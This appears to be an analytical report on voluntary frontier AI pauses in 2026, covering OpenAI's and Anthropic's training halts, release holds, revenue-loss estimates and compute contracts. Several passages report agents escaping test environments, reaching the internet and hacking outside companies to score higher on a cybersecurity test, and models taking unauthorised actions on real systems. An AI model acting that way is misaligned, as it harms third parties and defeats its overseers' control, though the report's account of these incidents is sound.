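# Keeping Staff, Revenue and Investors During a Voluntary Frontier AI Pause

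## What a company stops and what it keeps running

In a voluntary frontier pause, a company chooses to stop or delay the training, internal use or release of its most capable new models while it keeps selling its existing products. Frontier models are the most capable AI models of the day. Few companies build them, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the best known. A company pauses to give its safety work time to catch up with what its models can do. That work includes guarding models against theft, filtering out dangerous requests, and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.

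The older practice was to hold back a finished model. OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared malicious use, and spent seven months on alignment testing before releasing GPT-4. Until the summer of 2026, it had never paused training over safety concerns, according to the newsletter *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building the next ones. The second was that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of the frontier companies, asks the US government to support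 international tools for slowing automated AI development. It says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. A company that pauses voluntarily has to resist that pressure and bear the losses itself.

The definition excludes industry-wide slowdowns and suspensions imposed by a government. In a voluntary pause, customers keep the models they have and wait longer for the next one. In June 2026, by contrast, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and customers lost models they were already using. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) recounts the withdrawal, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* covers the effect on customers.

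### The forms of a pause

The first and largest stage of developing a frontier model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of data over weeks or months. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. The company then tests the model, lets its staff use it, and sells it. A company can interrupt this sequence at any point, and the stopping point largely determines which costs it faces.

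When a company delays pretraining, almost everything else continues, including sales, customer service, safety work, small experiments, and reinforcement learning on already pretrained models. Customers may see no difference for months. The company mainly loses some of its lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach its present capability, because its next generation of models arrives later. It may also have to pay for computers it booked for the run, even if they sit idle. Interrupting reinforcement learning has similar effects, but customers may notice them sooner because a model at that stage is closer to sale.

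A release hold keeps a finished model from customers until the company has met stated conditions. Older models stay on sale and research continues. The company mainly loses revenue, because it has paid for the training but cannot yet sell the model. A release hold does not have to slow the company's progress, because staff can keep using the model, including to build its successor. A company that worries about what the model might do unprompted therefore has to restrict internal use too.

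A waiting period temporarily stops a company from using a new model to build better ones. Amodei proposes writing such a rule into law. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes text from the proposal under which a significantly more capable model could not help to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. The quoted text does not stop the company from selling the model during that time. The main drawback is slower research, because capabilities researchers have to work with an older model. How much slower depends on how much better the new model is as a research assistant.

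The broadest pause stops all capabilities research, meaning all work that aims to make models more capable. A company could still sell and maintain its current models, and it could move its computers and staff to safety work. But it would face all the problems of a pause at once. Rivals would gain on it daily, it might owe money for computers it could not fully use, and many of its researchers would no longer have the kind of work they joined to do. No frontier company announced such a pause in 2026. Lifland's group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project wants one as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely.

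Companies have a commercial reason to prefer the narrower forms of pause. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets its core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes its claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. In *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a scenario on the forum LessWrong, the company loses perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day and tries the cheapest fixes before it stops training runs. That figure is a guess, but the real cases of 2026 also show a preference for partial measures.

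### OpenAI's training halt

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

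The details came on 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had stopped several kinds of work, for different lengths of time:

- Immediately after the incident it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly", then went through the workloads individually to decide which could resume.
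- For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to harden its research environments, to attack them as a test, and to extend its monitoring.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to supply that evidence.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the large run restarted on 28 August. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the time of publication.

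OpenAI's other reason, besides the break-in, was Astra, a model then in development. Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability. "Critical" is a threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model meets it if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily told the US administration it planned to delay the release. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

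Only one part of OpenAI's halt lasted the two weeks that most press reports gave, including *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The largest run was still on hold on 18 August and restarted ten days later, and a "significant number" of Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI did not say when the largest run had been due to start, so outsiders cannot work out how much time it lost. The company also gave no sum for what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did publish one figure for ongoing computing overhead. The new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers (inference means running a model rather than training it), and this overhead continues after training resumes.

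Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the halt. In comments reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying for a fixed period. OpenAI's handling of its largest run fits that description, since the company tied the restart to new safety and security requirements and announced no date in advance.

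### Anthropic's changes of pace in the summer

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, in which Claude, its family of models, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration at an outside tester had left the models with internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, lists what the company stopped in response.

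Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own evaluations. For several weeks it also paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for those models, which are sets of tasks, tools and scoring rules in which a model practises. During the pause it built classifiers, automatic filters that detect and block attempts to break out of a test or training environment. By the end of August the evaluations were running again and most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed a manual review, and others needed an updated classifier.

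Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described the scope of the pause much as the company did. A day later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The company's own account supports only the narrower version, although its statement that "the majority of RL [reinforcement learning] has resumed" leaves some doubt about how much had stopped. Anthropic did not say when the pause began, how many environments were involved, or whether it delayed any product launch.

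The same post describes a slowdown that came before the incidents. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that it had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning in a fraction of runs, which may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month, flagged over 10% of them as faulty, and returned those to use only after repairing them. It began a company-wide security effort the same month. Product teams paused most new features while about 150 product engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work. Much of what this slowdown delayed was new features for existing products, which delaying a future model would not have affected.

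Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's changes were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than more ad hoc decisions. Both companies had disclosed their training pauses in their own accounts, weeks after the pauses began. Each planned an outside review by METR, an independent evaluation group, but those reviews were to cover the incidents, not the pauses.

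### The announcement of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in an essay another slowdown, which no accident had prompted. The company had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes the essay as saying the time would go to improving "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

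Amodei said Anthropic delayed training its latest AI model "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision, according to Lotz (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Amodei called six weeks substantial because, by his essay's estimate, the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to twelve months.

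The announcement had three other parts. The first is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains any model that "advances the frontier". During that period, Anthropic will not use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that safety and security teams may use it from the start. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. Lifland still expects that the rule would slow progress more than the six-week delay does if Anthropic followed it for every new model.

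Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). These classifiers catch requests for help with, for example, a cyberattack. According to the same passage, Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

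The six weeks apply to the start of pretraining. The release hold ends when the classifiers are good enough, and Amodei set no date for that. Some coverage confused the two. Johnson's article describes the six weeks as a delay to the release of the latest model, and the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, gives a similar impression. The difference matters when estimating costs, because the release hold keeps back models that Anthropic could otherwise sell now, while the training delay affects a product that does not yet exist.

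Much of the company's work continues. Rojas found the whole current range still on sale, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November. Smaller-scale research also continues, and Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay. More than 100 technical employees are moving from capabilities teams to safety and security.

The model has no public name or launch date. Amodei did not say what standard the classifiers must reach, what would count as enough progress in January, what any of this costs, or when the release hold began. Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general release on 9 November, so the hold may have begun after that, or it may have delayed that launch. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

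### One delay or two

Anthropic had already told investors about a delay. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US securities regulator on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. That same day, Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported a delay of more than a month in training a new model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic had put off pretraining a new frontier base model to strengthen its safeguards against theft of the weights. The EconoTimes article doesn't give the dates or name the model.

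It could well be the delay that Amodei announced in November. Both concern the pretraining of a new frontier model and the protection of its weights, and "at least six weeks" is consistent with "more than a month". The dates fit if Anthropic had decided by late October to postpone a run due to start in November.

"Delayed for more than a month" more naturally describes a delay that is over, but on 26 October a postponement from November to January had not yet caused any delay. The phrase could refer to an earlier delay, perhaps during the security effort that began in April. Anthropic then put hardening its defences ahead of research where necessary, and some researchers rotated out of pretraining to help. One reason for the effort was that Mythos had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The reported disclosure also doesn't include better alignment, the second reason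 Amodei gave in November.

The public evidence does not show whether Anthropic delayed pretraining once or twice. Until the company gives dates, it is safer to count one delay of at least six weeks. Two delays would total more than ten weeks. If there was only one, anyone who read the prospectus before the shares began trading on 19 November already knew about it.

Two days after the filing, Mowshowitz interpreted the same prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. In his reading, it would accept embedded outside evaluators, but any other measure had to apply across the industry. The November steps go somewhat further, since no rival had to match them first.

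### The parties a pause depends on

A company can start any of these measures by itself, but it needs its customers, suppliers, staff and investors to tolerate them. Rojas points out that business customers plan around predictable release schedules, and they may switch to a rival with a more capable model. Computing suppliers hold long contracts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. Staff can leave, and Axios reports that several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently done so when the company announced its halt. Investors can sell their shares, although Anthropic's rose on the day of the November announcement. Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' interests against its public-benefit purpose and the interests of the people it affects. EconoTimes reports that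 the company warns these duties may conflict with its financial performance.

| Party | What the company needs from them | What they can do to shorten the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | To keep buying the existing models | Move their spending to a rival's newer model |
| Computing suppliers | To defer or rework payments for capacity left idle | Insist on full payment, so that each idle week uses up cash |
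| Staff | To stay, and to work on safety or smaller experiments | Leave for a company that is still training, or press managers to restart |
| Investors | To keep their shares and provide new money | Sell, or refuse new money until training or releases resume |
| Directors | To support the decision to pause | Tell management to resume, or replace the chief executive |

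## Estimating the revenue a pause costs

An AI company keeps earning revenue after it stops training, because customers pay for models that already exist. Software built on a model keeps sending it requests, and the customer keeps paying for each token, or small unit of text, that the model reads or writes. Willison (2026) reproduces July 2026 figures from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and tracks what its customers spend on AI. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of these US businesses' spending on Anthropic, the most of any Claude model, although it was neither the newest nor the most capable. Opus 4.6, on sale since about February, accounted for 6.9%, and Fable 5, the most capable model on the market, for 8.0%.

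The revenue losses from a pause come later, as lost growth and lost existing revenue. Lost growth is revenue the company would have gained without the pause. If its next model arrives late, existing customers cannot hand over the harder work that model would have done, so they have less reason to spend more. New customers choose rivals' newer models, which do more for the same price. Lost existing revenue is revenue the company already earns but loses when customers move work to a rival or when it has to cut prices to keep them.

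A company can miss out on a lot of growth even while its sales rise. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reports in *2026* (2026) that Google's share of business spending on direct access to models fell from 21% to 9% in a year. Over the same year, total business spending on deployed AI grew to more than five times its earlier level. If spending on direct access grew as fast, Google's sales of it more than doubled even though its share fell by more than half.

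A release hold reduces revenue from its first day, while a delay to pretraining reduces it only from the date the delayed model would have gone on sale, which may be many months later.

### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

Revenue growth can also fall sharply without a pause. Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to its amended prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its quarter-over-quarter growth fell to about 47%, from about 144% the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

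Part of that drop is arithmetic, since adding the same sum to a larger total is a smaller percentage increase. But SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) calculates that the added sum also shrank, from $6.84 billion to $5.40 billion. The slowdown came late in the quarter. Anthropic's run rate (one month's revenue times twelve) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, or about 18% a month. SaaStr estimates that revenue then grew only 3% to 4% a month in August and September.

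Anthropic's revenue grew by $1.44 billion less in the third quarter than in the second. The company told investors that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, roughly two fifths of the difference. The full effect of lower prices may be larger, because it is unclear whether that figure includes revenue lost when customers moved from an expensive Claude model to a cheaper one. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes most of the slowdown to falling prices. By early September, the average price businesses paid per million tokens had fallen 41% from its March peak, to 68 cents, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026).

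The summer holidays explain less of the third-quarter shortfall, which was about 8% of revenue. SaaStr compares them with the December holidays, when spending dipped by about 20% for two weeks, equal to about 3% of a quarter's spending. An August dip would have had to be about two and a half times as large to account for the shortfall. Ramp's heaviest spenders cut back in August and had restored most of that spending by September, which looks like a holiday effect. But this is a small group of firms and the data are noisy. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put their July spending at $7,400 per employee, and a later edition of the index put it at $9,873.

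Mowshowitz also cites customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, problems with the data-retention terms for Fable, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. The product complaints fit the timing poorly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that heavy users were already complaining of worse performance in April, yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled that quarter. Opus 4.8 was also the company's biggest earner in July. Astra can explain little because OpenAI didn't clear it for release until 1 September, with a month of the quarter left.

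An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, is a more likely cause of Anthropic's slowdown. OpenAI launched it in July at a much lower price than Fable 5, and by late August the company's annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of the quarter (Hammond 2026, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, Financial Times). Its revenue for the whole quarter was about $10 billion, up roughly 50% from $6.7 billion the quarter before, when it had grown 18% (Rike and Buchanan 2026, *AI to ROI News & Analysis*). OpenAI's growth sped up while Anthropic's slowed, even though OpenAI went through the same summer and cut its own prices. The season and falling prices therefore cannot fully explain the slowdown, and competition from a better-value model probably explains much of the rest.

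Anthropic's growth slowed just after it released Opus 5 in late July, so having a new model on sale did not prevent the slowdown. If a company pauses and its growth then falls by half, it cannot assume that the pause caused the whole drop. It has to estimate how fast it would have grown without the pause, and that rate can change quickly, as Anthropic's growth did in the third quarter.

### Models that customers could not buy

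In two episodes in 2026 Anthropic's best model existed but most customers could not use it. Both resemble a release hold.

On 9 June Anthropic began selling Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its first publicly available models above the Opus line. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred the company from providing them to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone, but Opus 4.8 and the rest of its range stayed on sale (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day.

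Hammond wrote in August that revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the order, but had since rebounded. Card data from another payments company also suggest a rebound. According to Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), Anthropic "retook the lead" from OpenAI in July, which implies that OpenAI had led in June. In Ramp's data, the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5%. These sources show no sign of customers leaving for good.

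Anthropic has not published the sales it lost, but they can be roughly estimated. In its first month back, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models. Based on its May and July run rates, Anthropic appears to have been earning about $4.6 billion a month in June. At the same share, Fable 5 would have brought in about $0.3 billion during the 19 days it was off the market. The true loss was probably smaller, because many customers would have paid Anthropic to use Opus 4.8 instead.

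Several things made the episode mild. Customers had had the models for only three days, so few could have built anything on them. The withdrawal was short, and OpenAI did not launch GPT-5.6 until July. In June the forecasting company FutureSearch left its central forecast of Anthropic's revenue unchanged, partly because the coding tool Claude Code ran on models the order did not cover. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), FutureSearch expected the damage to come instead from the precedent, since customers and investors now knew the government could switch off the company's best product. Anthropic later warned investors that government actions could cost it revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

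In the other episode, Anthropic itself chose to limit access. In spring 2026 it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

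Anthropic's sales grew faster than ever during the restriction. Its revenue run rate rose from $30 billion in April to more than $47 billion by late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Revenue might have grown even faster without the restriction, but there is no public figure for the sales Anthropic gave up. One guess, based on Fable 5's later performance, is that a model of this class would have brought in about $1.3 billion of $11.6 billion in second-quarter revenue if it had been on general sale all quarter and taken 11.4% of revenue. The $1.3 billion includes the sales lost to the June withdrawal.

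Some of those sales would have replaced sales of Opus. Anthropic may also have lacked the computers to serve a large new model to everyone; users who complained in April speculated that it was struggling to keep up with new customers. But a model with no equal on the market might have won more business than Fable 5 did in July, when it faced GPT-5.6. Either way, the lost revenue was modest because Anthropic's other models were still among the best available. A company whose older models had fallen behind would lose more by holding back a new one.

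### How fast business customers move

Customers can change supplier within weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic's share of US businesses rose to 34.4% and OpenAI's fell to 32.3%, which put Anthropic ahead for the first time (VentureBeat 2026, using Ramp's data). Menlo Ventures reports that after Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 in November 2025, traffic from AI agents tripled within a week on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models.

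Many customers can switch without finding a new supplier because they already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is about half of the businesses that paid for AI. A business that pays both can move most of its work from one to the other in an afternoon and still count as a customer of both.

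Individual models have short commercial lives. Opus 4.5 set off the boom in agents, yet eight months later it accounted for 0.7% of business spending on Anthropic. Opus 5 went on sale on 24 July 2026 and overtook Fable 5 in business spending within a month, according to Hammond. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 together still accounted for more than a third of spending that July. These figures suggest that a leading model earns well for about six months and very little after eight or nine. But they describe customers who moved mainly to newer Claude models. A paused company has no newer model to offer, so its old ones may sell for longer, or its customers may go to a rival. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's ability, has a half-life of 6 to 12 months.

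OpenAI's first half of 2026 is the closest real example of a frontier company falling behind while its products stayed on sale. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while Anthropic's more than doubled and passed it (The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*). The 18% growth unnerved investors, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). After GPT-5.6, the company recovered within a quarter. But OpenAI had kept releasing models, and the market was growing very fast, so a company that pauses in a slower market should expect to do worse.

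### A worked example

Suppose a company has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, about what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026, and that this would grow by 30% a quarter without a pause. The pause does not affect revenue in the first quarter, because the company is already selling its current models. In the next two quarters, revenue either stops growing or shrinks by 10% a quarter. All of these rates are assumptions.

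| Revenue, $ billion | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Loss over three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause, 30% growth | 22.1 | 28.7 | 37.3 | |
| Pause, growth stops | 22.1 | 22.1 | 22.1 | 21.9 |
| Pause, revenue shrinks 10% a quarter | 22.1 | 19.9 | 17.9 | 28.3 |

If growth stops but existing revenue holds steady, the company forgoes about $22 billion. If revenue shrinks, the loss is about $28 billion, of which $6.4 billion is existing revenue and the rest, more than three quarters, is lost growth.

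The calculation works for any growth rates. Let *R* be revenue in the first quarter of the pause, *g* the quarterly growth rate without a pause, and *p* the quarterly growth rate during it. The loss over the following two quarters is *R* × [(1 + *g*) + (1 + *g*)² − (1 + *p*) − (1 + *p*)²]. The next table applies this formula to different assumptions. Each case starts from $17 billion and assumes that revenue still grows at *g* in the first quarter of the pause.

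| Growth without a pause | Loss if revenue grows 10% a quarter during the pause | Loss if growth stops | Loss if revenue shrinks 10% a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $5.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| 20% | $6.7 billion | $13.1 billion | $19.0 billion |
| 30% | $15.0 billion | $21.9 billion | $28.3 billion |
| 47% | $33.0 billion | $40.8 billion | $48.0 billion |

The estimated loss depends most on the growth rate assumed without a pause. Lowering that rate from 30% to 20% reduces the estimate by almost $9 billion if growth stops during the pause. Raising the assumed growth during the pause from zero to 10% reduces it by about $7 billion. The rate without a pause is also harder to know, since nobody can observe it once the pause has begun.

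Growth of 30% a quarter looks high for Anthropic, given the evidence from the autumn. Growth of 3% to 4% a month compounds to between 9% and 12% a quarter. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates a run rate of $80 billion at the end of October, which would be 23% more than in July. But in Kharazian's data, business spending on Anthropic's tokens rose only 0.5% in October, against 2.1% for OpenAI. If revenue would otherwise have grown 10% to 20% a quarter, a pause that stopped growth would cost between $6 billion and $13 billion over the three quarters.

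A six-week delay costs less than a two-quarter stop. One way to estimate the loss is to assume that all revenue after the first quarter arrives six weeks late. At 30% quarterly growth, each later quarter brings in about 11% less, and the loss over two quarters is about $7.5 billion. At 20% growth, it is about $4.3 billion. Both figures are probably too high, because they assume that all growth depends on the delayed model, and because Anthropic expects smaller-scale research to recover some of the lost time. If the pause delays pretraining, the losses would come in later quarters, when the delayed model was due on the market.

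The three-quarter total can also be too low, because revenue stays lower after the pause ends. In the main example, the company is then earning $22.1 billion a quarter instead of $37.3 billion. Even if it returns to 30% growth, it earns almost $20 billion less in the next quarter alone than it would have without the pause. The gap closes sooner if the delayed model wins back customers as quickly as GPT-5.6 did for OpenAI. Lower spending on computing power can offset some of the lost revenue, since the company has fewer customers to serve, but only if it has not already committed to pay for that power.

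The example also leaves out the revenue that the safety work itself could cost, since better misuse filters might drive away some customers who break Anthropic's rules. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned 5% to 7% of its revenue from customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026). On revenue of $17 billion a quarter, that is $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement could reduce revenue but did not estimate by how much.

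### What limits the loss

Older models bring in most of the money during a pause, and many customers are content with them. Hammond quotes Miles Clements, of the Anthropic investor Accel, saying that most customers don't need the most advanced models. But falling prices threaten that revenue. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in August, and Chinese developers were selling even cheaper alternatives, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). Kharazian found that average token prices fell another 21% in the month to early November. If a paused company matches such cuts, it keeps the customers but loses part of the revenue. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the appliance maker Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

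A company can also improve its products without pretraining a new model, for example by building better tools around an existing one or making it cheaper to run. Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of launch and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group. New uses can also grow quickly. Between June and October, customer support rose from 0.8% to 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and Kharazian expects such work to go to fast, cheap models.

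This has limits too, because engineering teams still accounted for 72% of that spending, and they buy the most capable models. The largest jumps in revenue have followed new models. Epoch AI, a research group, traces OpenAI's more than tenfold growth in 2023 to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and suggests that coding agents became good enough for a similar surge around the time of Opus 4.5. A pause can also pull people away from improving the products, as Anthropic's security effort did in the spring.

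Long contracts protect less revenue during a pause than the size of the customers suggests. An analyst says in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that Anthropic's revenue "looks repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Customers who pay by the token can reduce their usage without ending the contract. A guaranteed minimum would protect revenue only up to that minimum, and the customer may ask for a discount in return.

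Some customers value a reliable supplier above the best model. Many companies use Claude Code in their compliance procedures and in their automated systems for testing and releasing software, and PitchBook's analysts think a rival's better model would not easily displace it. Such customers may accept a pause if the service stays stable and the company tells them what to expect, but they may not accept an open-ended hold on releases or a supplier that seems likely to lose access to its own models. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

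### Signs that customers are leaving

The number of customers is a poor warning sign, because a business that has moved nearly all its work elsewhere may still pay for a few subscriptions. A company can see trouble earlier in these figures:

- Spending by the largest customers, month by month. About 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Rijo reports that some 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million over the previous year, few enough for the company to follow one by one.
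- Tokens used, alongside revenue. If usage rises while revenue stays flat, falling prices or cheaper models are the likely cause. If usage falls at customers whose own business is growing, they are probably sending the work to a rival.
- The company's share of spending among customers who also pay a rival. Anthropic took 60.5% of all token spending by Ramp's businesses in the week ending 23 October, according to SaaStr. A fall during a pause would appear here before customers cancelled anything.
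- Net revenue retention, which compares what last year's customers spend now with what they spent then. Anthropic's was about 900% at the end of September, so those customers were spending about nine times as much. A falling figure that is still above 100% means slower growth. Below 100%, existing customers as a group are spending less than they did a year ago. Because it looks back a full year, it reacts slowly to a pause of a few months.
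- Discounts at renewal. If customers stay only at lower prices, the company is already losing existing revenue.

Each of these needs to be compared with rivals over the same weeks, because a fall across the whole market would not be the result of the pause. Outsiders can make part of that comparison with Ramp's data, although start-ups and technology companies make up a larger share of Ramp's customers than of the economy.

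## Paying for computing capacity during a pause

A pause can cut a company's revenue, but the company still owes most of its computing bill. Frontier companies rent most of their computers and must reserve them years before they know how much revenue the capacity will bring in. Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that a company that reserves too little loses customers to competitors, while one that reserves too much may not earn enough to pay for it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario that it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

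### How companies buy capacity

Anthropic's largest contracts are with cloud companies, which rent out computers in their own data centres. These are take-or-pay contracts, under which Anthropic owes a minimum amount "regardless of actual usage", its prospectus says. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms on which each contract can end.

| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
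|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | As above, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

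The Google figure comes from the November amendment to the prospectus; the October version gave about $114.5 billion. The first three minimums add up to $276.2 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Late delivery of a data centre therefore postpones the bill, but delaying a training run does not.

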